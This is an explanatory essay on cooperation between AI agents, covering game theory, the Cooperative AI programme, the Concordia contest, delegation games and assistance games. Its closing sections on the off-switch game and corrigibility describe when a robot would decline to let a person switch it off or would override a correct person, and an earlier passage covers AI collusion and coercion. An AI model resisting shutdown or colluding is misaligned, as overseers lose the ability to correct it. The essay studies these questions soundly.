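# What cooperation means for AI agents with different values: helping, trading and deliberating

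## Three meanings of cooperation and the terms needed to compare them

CORE Econ's *Cooperation, negotiation, and conflicts of interest*, part of an economics textbook, defines cooperation as participation in a common project whose purpose is mutual benefit. Under this definition, the parties don't need an agreement. Some cooperate out of altruism or a sense of fairness, and others do so to follow a social norm or because they will meet again and how they act now will have consequences later.

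Cooperation between AI agents is a practical matter because companies and individuals hand work to these agents, which are programs that pursue goals on someone's behalf, and the agents interact with one another. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major role. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect interactions between AI systems to become more common and the stakes to rise.

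Suppose agent A manages the restoration of a wetland, agent B manages the digitisation of an archive, and each cares only about its own project. What would it mean for A to cooperate with B?

Researchers give cooperation between two agents, A and B, at least three meanings. A could help B better achieve B's own goals, whether or not A gains. A could trade with B, agreeing on a joint plan that each expects to leave it better off than no agreement would. Or A could deliberate with B, reasoning together about facts or principles. Unlike helping and trading, deliberation may change what either agent values.

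### Five outcomes for two agents

Game theorists describe an agent's values with utility, a number that represents how highly the agent ranks an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists want the concept to apply to any kind of agent, such as a person, a bee, a firm or a country, so utility need not measure pleasure or any other feeling. Ordinal utility represents only the order of an agent's preferences. If an agent prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that order just as well as 7,326, 12.6 and minus one million. Cardinal utility also represents the relative size of the gaps between outcomes, which matters when an agent has to weigh risks.

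A and B each have skills that the other's project could use. The table gives invented utilities for five things they might do.

| Outcome | Utility for A | Utility for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement: each works alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Small swap: each does one minor job for the other | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Full swap: each does every job it is better placed to do | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Swap favouring A: B does more of the work | 7 | 3 | 10 |
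| A serves B: A drops the wetland and works on the archive | 1 | 10 | 11 |

"No agreement" is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. All three swaps are Pareto improvements over "No agreement". "A serves B" is not, because A gets 1 instead of 2.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available change would make one party better off without making another worse off. The small swap is not Pareto-optimal, because the full swap gives each agent 5 instead of 4. The full swap, the swap favouring A and "A serves B" are all Pareto-optimal, and together they make up the Pareto frontier, the set of all such outcomes. Joint welfare is a single score for a group's outcome, most simply the sum of its members' utilities. The Cooperative AI research programme defines cooperation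 in terms of joint welfare.

An outcome can meet one of these criteria and fail another. "A serves B" has the largest sum and is Pareto-optimal, but A would do better to walk away. The small swap benefits both agents, but both could have gained more. The full swap and the swap favouring A are both Pareto-optimal and have the same sum, so A and B would need a further rule about what counts as a fair split to choose between them.

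A and B would still disagree about what to do even if each aimed only to help the other. A would pick "A serves B", where B gets 10, while B would pick the swap favouring A, where A gets 7.

Whether an outcome is Pareto-optimal also depends on which options are available. Suppose the agents could draw lots, choosing the swap favouring A with probability two thirds and "A serves B" with probability one third. A would expect 5 and B about 5.3. The full swap would no longer be Pareto-optimal, because the lottery is as good for A and better for B. The verdicts above assume that the agents can choose only among the five rows.

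### What adding utilities assumes

The last column of the table treats a unit of A's utility as equal to a unit of B's, but nothing in either agent's preferences supports this. If all of A's numbers are multiplied by ten, they still describe the same agent, with the same ranking and the same proportions between the gaps. The sums, however, become 22, 44, 55, 73 and 20. "A serves B" drops from the highest sum to the lowest, and the swap favouring A now has the highest. The Pareto verdicts stay the same because they never compare A's utility with B's.

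People have long doubted that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Binmore (2009) opens *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* with Jeremy Bentham's remark that adding up different people's happiness is like adding apples to pears. He says there are at least as many views on how to make such comparisons as there are authors on the subject. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

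Arrow's position is a strong one, and people do make such comparisons whenever they decide whose need is greater. But these comparisons need a common scale, which somebody has to supply. For two agents that work for the same company, the scale might be the company's profit. For a wetland and an archive with different owners, there is no obvious scale, so a claim that "A serves B" maximises joint welfare is only as well justified as the choice of units behind it.

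### Mixed motives

A and B are in a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both prefer any of the swaps to no agreement, but A wants the swap that favours it and B wants the full swap. Thomas Schelling thought almost all decisions involving several people are mixed-motive, according to *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a Nobel Prize background paper on that year's economics laureates. Chess is an exception, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

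Common-payoff games are at the opposite extreme. All players receive the same payoff, so their interests cannot conflict, but they can still fail to coordinate. The Nobel Prize paper describes a game in which two people each name a positive integer without communicating, and both get an award if the numbers match. Most people choose 1, and they succeed because the smallest positive integer stands out. Two agents without a shared sense of what stands out could fail even though they want the same thing.

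When interests conflict, pursuing a better share can destroy the deal. Schelling observed that a bargainer may gain by giving up some of its own options, as a general does by burning the bridges behind his troops. A might irrevocably commit to accepting only the swap that favours A. If B can't make a similar commitment, its best reply is to give in, since 3 is better than 2. But if B has also committed to accepting only the full swap, both end up at the disagreement point. CORE Econ similarly notes that negotiations often fail because there are several ways to cooperate and each benefits some parties more than others.

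### Why agents may miss an outcome that both prefer

Agreeing on a plan does not guarantee that anyone carries it out. Suppose A and B have agreed to the full swap, and each must decide whether to do its share without seeing what the other does. Each agent's effort is worth 2 to itself if spent on its own project, or 5 to the other agent if spent on the other's project. The utilities, A's first, are as follows.

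| | B does its share | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does its share** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A withholds** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B does its share, A gets 7 by withholding and only 5 by doing its own. If B withholds, A gets 2 by withholding and nothing by doing its share. Withholding is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both withhold and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by doing their shares.

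This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a version about trade. Bill has a blue cap but would rather have a red one, and Rose has a red cap but would rather have a blue one. Each decides alone whether to hand over their cap, and both keep theirs. A market has to overcome or avoid this problem to make exchange possible.

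The argument also applies to agents that are not selfish. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it. Each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar. If both give to the climate, the result is worth 40,000 units to each fund; if both clean streets, it is worth 30,000 to each. If only one cleans streets, the result is worth 50,000 to that fund and 20,000 to the other. Each fund therefore does better by cleaning streets, whatever the other does. So both clean streets, and by the values of both funds the money does less good than if both had given to the climate.

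Agents can fail to cooperate even when they have nearly the same values. In another of their examples, two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice determines the quality of the service. Each agent's utility is the quality of the service plus a small bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if both chose the same. When both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other then has reason to drop to 5. The undercutting stops only when both have chosen 0 and each gets 2. This is the game's only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither agent could gain by changing its choice alone.

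By convention, the move that leads to the better joint outcome is called "cooperate" and the other "defect". Cooperating is an act of help, because it benefits the other agent whatever that agent does, and also one half of a trade, because both agents benefit when both cooperate. An agent that simply wants to help would cooperate even if it knew its partner was going to defect, but a trader would not. A researcher who sees an agent cooperate with a cooperative partner therefore cannot tell whether the agent is a helper or a trader.

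For traders, the remedy is an agreement they can rely on, or future dealings valuable enough to deter cheating. Schelling held that many agreements last only because the parties would lose later opportunities to agree if they cheated now. If they expect no later dealings, he suggested, they can create the same incentive by dividing one large exchange into consecutive parts. The Nobel Prize paper gives a biological example, the black hamlet, a reef fish that carries both sperm and eggs. Eggs take more resources to produce than sperm, so if a fish laid all of its eggs at once, its partner might leave before laying any in return. The fish instead take turns laying a few eggs at a time and fertilising the other's. A and B could likewise treat the small swap as the first instalment of the full one.

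### Cooperative game theory

The name "cooperative game theory" is misleading. The field studies games in which players can make binding agreements before play begins, whereas in non-cooperative game theory nobody can enforce a player's choice of strategy (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*).

In non-cooperative theory, the analyst starts with what each player can do and works out where their separate choices lead, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. In cooperative theory, as Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* presents it, the analyst starts with every possible coalition, meaning any group of one or more players, and lists the payoffs each coalition can obtain for its members. In the wetland and archive example, A alone can obtain a payoff of 2, B alone can obtain 2, and the pair can obtain any of the three outcomes on the Pareto frontier. The theory assumes that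 A will keep its word.

A coalition in cooperative game theory need not be cooperative in the ordinary sense. For example, a cartel that fixes prices against its customers is a coalition. Conitzer and Oesterheld call the terminology confusing and explain that their own work on how AI agents might come to cooperate relies mainly on non-cooperative game theory. This suits their purpose, since the hard part is often explaining why an agreement would hold at all.

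### Caring about another's success and needing it

Game theory takes an agent's utilities as given and does not explain why one agent comes to work towards another's goal. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi addressed that question in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997), which treats "goal adoption" as a basic ingredient of exchange, cooperation and organisation. An agent adopts another's goal when it comes to have that goal just because it believes the other has it. If A works on the archive because B wants it finished, and would stop if B lost interest, A has adopted B's goal.

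An agent can adopt another's goal for reasons other than kindness. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, separates three motives for adoption. The first is free help, which he thinks is rare, where the adopting agent seeks no further advantage for itself. The second is exchange, for which he cites Adam Smith's observation that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker rather than their benevolence. The baker has to understand what the customer wants and provide it, but does so only to be paid. The third is what he calls strict cooperation, where two agents depend on each other for one and the same goal.

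Castelfranchi separates exchange from strict cooperation because cheating works differently in them. In an exchange, A needs B's help with the wetland and B needs A's help with the archive, so an agent that has already received its part gains by withholding what it owes. When agents share a goal, he argues, an agent that cheats undermines its own goal. If a flood threatened both the wetland and the archive, and only the two agents together could hold it back, A would ruin its own project by withholding its labour.

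That holds as long as each contribution is necessary and nothing else tempts the agents away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses soldiers who all want their line to hold. Each can reason that his presence will probably not decide the battle and that staying may get him killed. So they all run, and they lose a battle they all wanted to win. A shared goal removes the motive to cheat only when it matters more to each agent than what that agent risks or gives up by pursuing it.

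The difference between free help and exchange is the difference between caring about another's success and needing it. To show this in the table, let A's overall utility be its own number plus some weight *w* times B's number (which again assumes a common scale). If A merely needs B, *w* is zero. A will then work for B as long as B works for A in return, but will never choose "A serves B". Once *w* exceeds 1/8, A prefers serving B to no agreement, because 1 + 10*w* is then greater than 2 + 2*w*. Above 6/7, A prefers serving B to everything else in the table. Between these values A still prefers a swap, so an observer who saw A and B carry out the full swap would learn little about how much A cares. The observer would learn more by seeing what A does when B has nothing left to offer.

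Deliberation is harder to represent in the table because it can change the numbers. Suppose B points out that the archive contains a century of records on the wetland's water levels. A might then rate "A serves B" at 6 instead of 1, and both agents would prefer it to the full swap. A has learned a fact, but its aims are the same. Now suppose that discussion instead convinces A that historical records matter in their own right. Its rating of "A serves B" also rises, but the outcome is good by A's new values and bad by its old ones, so whether the conversation left A better off depends on which values we use to judge it.

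Castelfranchi lists influence, which means changing another agent's goals, among the basic social moves, and he counts manipulation as influence. Deliberation differs from manipulation in that both parties offer reasons and both may change their minds. But B has no incentive here to deliberate rather than manipulate. If A is persuaded to give up the full swap to serve B, B goes from 5 to 10 whether the argument was good or bad.

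## The Cooperative AI research programme: cooperation as raising joint welfare

Cooperative AI researchers set aside this kind of persuasion and take each agent's basic preferences as given. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named the field and set out its agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, written for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They describe a problem of cooperation as one where agents have opportunities to improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Cooperative AI research tries to help people and machines find such improvements.

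Dafoe and colleagues contrast Cooperative AI with AI alignment, the effort to give an AI system the preferences intended by its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. They call alignment a "vertical" problem because the principal's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, where the wishes of several principals all count. Agent A could want exactly what the wetland's owner wants and still fail to cooperate with the archive's agent.

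They also think machine-learning researchers had put too much effort into games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, which leave no room for cooperation. Such games are rare. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, counting only how each player ranks the four outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Yet roughly 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations on multi-agent topics went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

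### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

Dafoe and colleagues ask for research on four capabilities and illustrate them with small games. One of these capabilities, understanding, means taking into account what other agents want, believe and are likely to do. In the example, two researchers are choosing a problem to work on. One strongly prefers problem C, while the other would be happy with C or D as long as they work together. If the second researcher doesn't know this, she may pick D. Each then works alone, and both are worse off than if they had chosen C.

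Players sometimes need to communicate even when they know each other's preferences perfectly. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go after a stag get 1 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. Hunting hare is the safe choice for a hunter who doubts that the other will go after the stag, so both may end up with 0. If one of them announces "stag" and the other believes it, both have reason to hunt the stag.

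Talking does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player gains by defecting whatever the other has said. The players need a way to commit themselves. If A could bind itself to do its share of the full swap if and only if B does the same, B would get 5 by doing its share and 2 by withholding, so B would do its share.

Norms and institutions can help agents cooperate when their own abilities fall short. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation through tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Courts make contracts binding, and ratings on shopping sites give sellers a reputation to protect. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, and so changing the game, is the harder and more important problem.

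### Does raising joint welfare mean that everyone gains?

If joint welfare is the sum of utilities, the wetland and archive agents raise it most by choosing "A serves B", although A would be better off with no agreement. From A's side, this looks more like a sacrifice than cooperation.

Dafoe and colleagues do not say that joint welfare is a sum, and a footnote in their paper suggests a stricter reading. It describes cooperation as a mutually beneficial set of actions, chosen when the players could have ended up with something worse for them. On this reading, "A serves B" is not cooperation, because A loses. All three swaps are cooperation, including the small one, which leaves both agents with less than they could have had.

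The paper also mentions a weaker standard, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. If B could transfer 4 units of its utility to A, "A serves B" would give A 5 and B 6, which is better than the full swap. But the standard requires only that such a transfer be possible, so the outcome passes even if B keeps all 10. The arrangement is a trade only if B makes the transfer; otherwise A has simply helped B.

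### Definitions inside the field

*Cooperative AI*, an introductory post by an employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work in the field, lists six descriptions of the field. They include studying problems of cooperation, improving joint welfare, and building cooperative machines or tools that help people cooperate. She had found no concise definition, and concludes that the field is too new to have an agreed one. However, the wording of all six descriptions appears in Dafoe and colleagues' paper, so the list is better evidence that one paper described the field broadly than that researchers disagree about it.

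She prefers a different definition from theirs, in which cooperative intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many other agents. The agent's own goals come first, so A shows no cooperative intelligence by abandoning the wetland. All three swaps qualify because the definition sets no minimum for how much welfare A must add or how much of its own payoff it should give up. In a later comment under the post, she says she would now emphasize mixed-motive settings more.

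The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a section of its online curriculum, describes the formal definition of a cooperative agent as "an ongoing area of research" and asks students to try writing one. It also gives a practical reason to include the agent's own goals in the definition, suggesting that most people and companies would choose an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always prioritises the common good.

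### Pareto-optimal equilibria

Theorists commonly judge a learning algorithm by whether it settles into a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing its choice alone. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) objects that many equilibria are bad for everyone, as when both hunters in a stag hunt go after hare. He argues that if a game has at least one Nash equilibrium that is also Pareto-optimal, the agents should settle into one of those. This standard does not require anyone to add utilities, and Baumann considers it weak enough to be realistic, since agents fail it only by missing an "easy win" that would benefit both.

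In the wetland and archive example, suppose each agent names a plan. If they name the same one, it becomes a binding contract. Otherwise they work alone. Both naming the small swap is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by naming something else, but it fails Baumann's standard because both would be better off with the full swap. The full swap and the swap favouring A both pass. "A serves B" is Pareto-optimal but not an equilibrium, because A can refuse it and get 2 by working alone.

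The standard does not apply to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as Baumann acknowledges. The game's only equilibrium is mutual defection, which is not Pareto-optimal, so the agents have no Pareto-optimal equilibrium to reach. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) compares equilibria only with each other, so an equilibrium counts as Pareto-optimal unless another one gives both players strictly more. Oddly, mutual defection then qualifies, because it is the only equilibrium. Two agents that withhold their labour and get 2 each would count as successful under this definition, even though they could have had 5 each.

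Whether an agent meets Baumann's standard also depends on its opponent. No algorithm can reach a cooperative outcome with an opponent that always defects, so he suggests starting with opponents that use the same or a similar algorithm. He also considers a stronger standard that requires agents to reach the equilibrium with the highest joint welfare, but he expects this to be very hard when agents have different ideas of fairness.

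### The Concordia contest

Agents that do well with copies of themselves may do badly with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents built on large language models (LLMs) cope with unfamiliar partners and situations. It defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains across many environments and with many co-players. The paper reports on a contest at NeurIPS 2024 that used Concordia, a simulator in which agents act by writing text and a "game master" determines what happens.

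The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, which could give an agent a memory or do its calculations. In the five types of scenario, merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers ranked the agents on scenarios the teams had not seen.

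There were two types of scenario. In a "resident" scenario, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent and a few were background agents that behaved differently. This tested whether the copies would keep cooperating with each other when outsiders were present. In a "visitor" scenario, most of the players were background agents, and the submitted agent had to work out how they behaved.

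The organisers decided beforehand which strategies in each scenario were cooperative, so that they would not have to compare one player's welfare with another's. Their protocol scores an agent by the proportion of players who end up cooperating with one another. An agent can therefore fail even if it cooperates, like a worker who goes on strike and persuades nobody to join.

This removes the need for a common scale of utility but relies heavily on the organisers' judgement. In the strike scenario, striking is the cooperative choice because higher wages benefit all the workers. But the scenario also includes the boss, who has to pay those wages, so calling the strike cooperative depends on a judgement that the workers are the relevant group.

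The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest score possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Results varied widely, and in one scenario the average was close to 90% of the maximum. Agents struggled most in scenarios that the organisers had judged in advance to require skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each such requirement lowered the expected score by ten to twenty percentage points.

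These numbers are weak evidence of what later and larger models can do, since Smith and colleagues chose Gemma 2 partly for its low cost and reported contest results for no other model. Several participants also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than in the final evaluation, so the low final scores may partly reflect teams tuning their agents too closely to the public scenarios. The evaluation had only 14 unseen scenarios, a small sample for a claim about cooperation in general.

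### Delegation games

When a deal between two AI agents goes badly for their owners, the cause may be a disloyal agent, an incompetent one, or two loyal and competent agents that cannot work together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) set out to measure these causes separately in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each owner, or "principal", hands all decisions to its own agent, and the agents then play the game with each other.

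In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. The Autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront road 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each of them by 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road.

| | Second car: Autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
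| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, which mostly run from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, after rescaling both to a common size. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences 0. A car that takes the Autobahn although its passenger loves the sea has an alignment problem.
- **Individual capability** is 1 − ε, where an agent's reply to the others gets it a fraction 1 − ε of the way from its worst available payoff to its best. A car that cannot work out which road is better for it has a capability problem.
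- **Collective alignment** compares each agent's utilities with the group's average and counts strong preferences for more. It reaches 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. The two cars fall short because each wants the Autobahn to itself.
- **Collective capability** is, for agents that each play perfectly, the share they close of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the highest possible welfare.

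Welfare here is the average of the players' utilities. The only equilibrium is for both cars to take the Autobahn, which gives an average of 3, while taking different roads gives an average of 4. Two cars that jam the Autobahn therefore have a collective capability of 0, however well each one serves its passenger.

But the car that moves to the beachfront goes from 3 to 2. If the cars meet only once, joint welfare rises at that car's expense, just as it does when A serves B. Both would gain from tossing a fair coin for the Autobahn, since each could then expect 4. Raising the average can also benefit both over a series of journeys. Without a coin toss or repeated journeys, one car's refusal to give way still counts as a failure of cooperation under the measure of collective capability.

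The weights cause another difficulty. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect scores on individual alignment, individual capability and collective capability guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome for the principals but not the highest welfare, because the agents may use a different scale from their principals.

Suppose A's agent multiplies its principal's utilities by ten, as in the earlier wetland and archive example. The agent is still perfectly aligned with its principal. But if the two agents maximise the sum of their own utilities, they now choose the swap favouring A, which gives A's principal 7 instead of 1, even though "A serves B" has the larger sum for the principals. If principals can choose the scale their agents use, each has a reason to exaggerate.

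In simulations on randomly generated games, the principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment was much easier to estimate from observed behaviour than capability, because an observer who sees only what the agents did may never learn what they could have achieved.

### Whose welfare counts

Dafoe and colleagues say the problem of improving joint welfare is relatively well defined "for any given situation and set of agents", but somebody has to choose the set. They distinguish an individual perspective, where a researcher tries to help one agent achieve its goals among others, from a planner perspective, where the aim is "some notion of social welfare" for a whole population. They look to social choice theory for ways to combine preferences and divide gains fairly, and ask whether its standard axioms still suit groups of humans and machines.

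Sourbut and colleagues use the plain average and say that their concepts do not depend heavily on this choice. Baumann allows either a sum or a formula from bargaining theory. A theorist can reasonably leave the choice open, but an engineer who trains an agent to raise joint welfare has to decide whom to include and how much each party's utility counts.

Whether a deal raises joint welfare can depend on who is counted. Suppose the full swap diverts water and floods a farm, lowering the farmer's welfare by 7 on the same scale. The swap adds 6 to the joint welfare of A and B, but once the farmer is counted, it lowers joint welfare by 1 and is no longer a Pareto improvement.

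Dafoe and colleagues discuss at length how better cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. Criminals cooperate through cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on the dark web, bidders collude in auctions, and students share answers in exams. Dafoe and colleagues also cite work in economics and law which argues that pricing algorithms may increase the risk of collusion between firms even without explicit communication. A society may do well to forbid cooperation of this kind.

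The capabilities that help agents cooperate can also help them coerce. An agent can use its understanding of another's preferences to choose what to threaten, and if it can make credible promises, it can also make credible threats. The Foundation employee had the same worry when she first read the list of capabilities, and she thinks researchers should work out how to promote the beneficial uses while suppressing the harmful ones. She adds that the Foundation had made detecting and preventing collusion between AI models a grant priority.

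Coercion can also be part of cooperation, as when courts punish people who break contracts. Loftin and colleagues describe a strategy in which an AI agent imitates members of a population until it finds an efficient way of playing with its partner. The agent then commits to its side of that arrangement, so an adaptable partner either goes along or moves to something better. The researchers call this second stage, which secures the good outcome, "coercive".

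In reply to these concerns, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely distributed gains in cooperative skill tend to improve welfare overall. They argue that those who cooperate benefit by definition, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train. In biological and human history, larger cooperative structures also seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic ones.

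The hypothesis depends heavily on the words "widely distributed". A cartel's customers can lose more than its members gain, because the higher price prevents some purchases. The customers might defend themselves if they were equally good at organising, but the hypothesis gives them little reassurance if only the sellers have capable agents. Dafoe and colleagues leave open when the benefits to insiders outweigh the harm to outsiders.

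### Cooperating too much

An agent can also harm its own principal by cooperating too readily, and some measures reward this. Loftin and colleagues score an agent by its "altruistic regret", which is how far its partner's payoff falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is the partner's payoff in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner. In the contract game above, B's benchmark is 3. If A serves B, B gets 10, so A beats the benchmark by 7 but ruins its own project. Loftin and colleagues expect that outcomes good for the partner will in practice be good for the agent too, which is true of the full swap but not of "A serves B".

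Baumann represents an agent's degree of cooperation by a weight α between 0 and 1. The agent maximises V₁ + αV₂, where V₁ is its own expected payoff and V₂ is the other agent's. At α = 1, which he calls full cooperation, A would give up the wetland. He suggests that an agent guard against exploitation by estimating its partner's weight and roughly matching it, as a graded form of tit-for-tat. A would struggle to estimate B's weight from B's choice in the table, because a selfish B and a fully cooperative B would both choose "A serves B", which is B's best option at every weight from 0 to 1.

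*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) measures cooperation by whether LLM agents jointly meet the requirements of a shared task, such as being in the right places at the same time. The agents all work towards one total score, so none has a payoff of its own to give away. Agents that spend too long talking and replanning have less time to complete tasks.

The Concordia organisers included some scenarios with uncooperative co-players and told participants to avoid needless losses. In delegation games, the measure of individual capability directly penalises an agent that lets others exploit it. If A does its share while B withholds, A's score is 0 because it gets a payoff of 0 when it could have had 2. But A's score is also 0 if both do their share, because it gets 5 when it could have had 7 by cheating. An observer can tell the two cases apart only by looking at what the pair achieved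 together, which is 5 each when both did their share, and 0 for A and 7 for B when only A did.

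## Assistance games: a machine that takes a person's goals as its own

Helping is easier to measure when the helper has no payoff of its own. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and both receive the person's payoff. This makes it a common-payoff game, but only the person knows the goal, so the machine has to work out what would help.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed such a game as an improvement on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone's behaviour and infers the goals behind it. One flaw it identified in the ordinary method is that a robot that watched people in the morning and copied their goals would want coffee for itself. The robot's one fixed objective should instead be to get the person what she wants, and it should learn what that is along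 the way.

The other flaw is that the ordinary method assumes people act as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A person who wanted the robot's help would explain these things and let it practise, even if its first cups were bad.

### How the game works

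The game, CIRL for short, begins with a random draw of a goal, written θ, and a starting situation. Both players know how likely each goal is, but only the person sees which one was drawn. At each step both players act, and each sees what the other did. They have the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the goal. The robot then updates its probabilities for the possible goals, and the next step begins.

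The robot gets more reward if it knows θ, so it has a reason to ask questions and watch the person even if nobody programs it to. The person has a reason to teach the robot, because a better-informed robot gets more reward for her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and her choice of items leads to the following results.

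| Person makes | Value of her items | Robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two staples. The robot would infer that she prefers staples, without knowing how slight the preference is, and would make 90 of them. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

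Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid before the robot had to navigate alone. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly chosen goals, the robot did better after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones. Because the demonstrators were simulated, this is evidence that teaching would help the robot, but not that people teach this way.

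### The off switch

A machine that is unsure of the goal also has a reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and the person judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting at once, even though the robot has no instruction to obey and the action is probably good by its own estimate.

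The gain shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*.

| Chance that the person errs | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The robot stops deferring when the person errs more often than the robot expects to. In this example, acting at once would be a mistake 40% of the time, so the robot defers to anyone who errs less often. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, it would defer only to someone who erred less than 5% of the time. A completely certain robot has no reason to defer to anyone who might err.

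Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot decides using its own probability estimates. If it is 95% sure and mistaken, it will override a person who is right while trying to help her. The off-switch argument therefore protects people only if the machine is about as uncertain as it should be.

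A robot may also be hard to correct even if it leaves its off switch alone, because it misreads what people do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the first shape, while placing it at the side or on top is equally good for the second.

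Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.25. If she places a block at the side, a robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone raises its estimate to 0.4. This is still below one half, so the robot completes the second shape. It would also complete the second shape if she placed the block on top, so she has no way to stop it.

A robot that expects her to teach would reason that if she wanted the second shape, she could have shown it by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where both players can match each goal to a distinct action.

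Other researchers worry that this kind of robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. That control is an advantage, but someone who wanted the second shape and placed a side block without thinking would now get the wrong shape.

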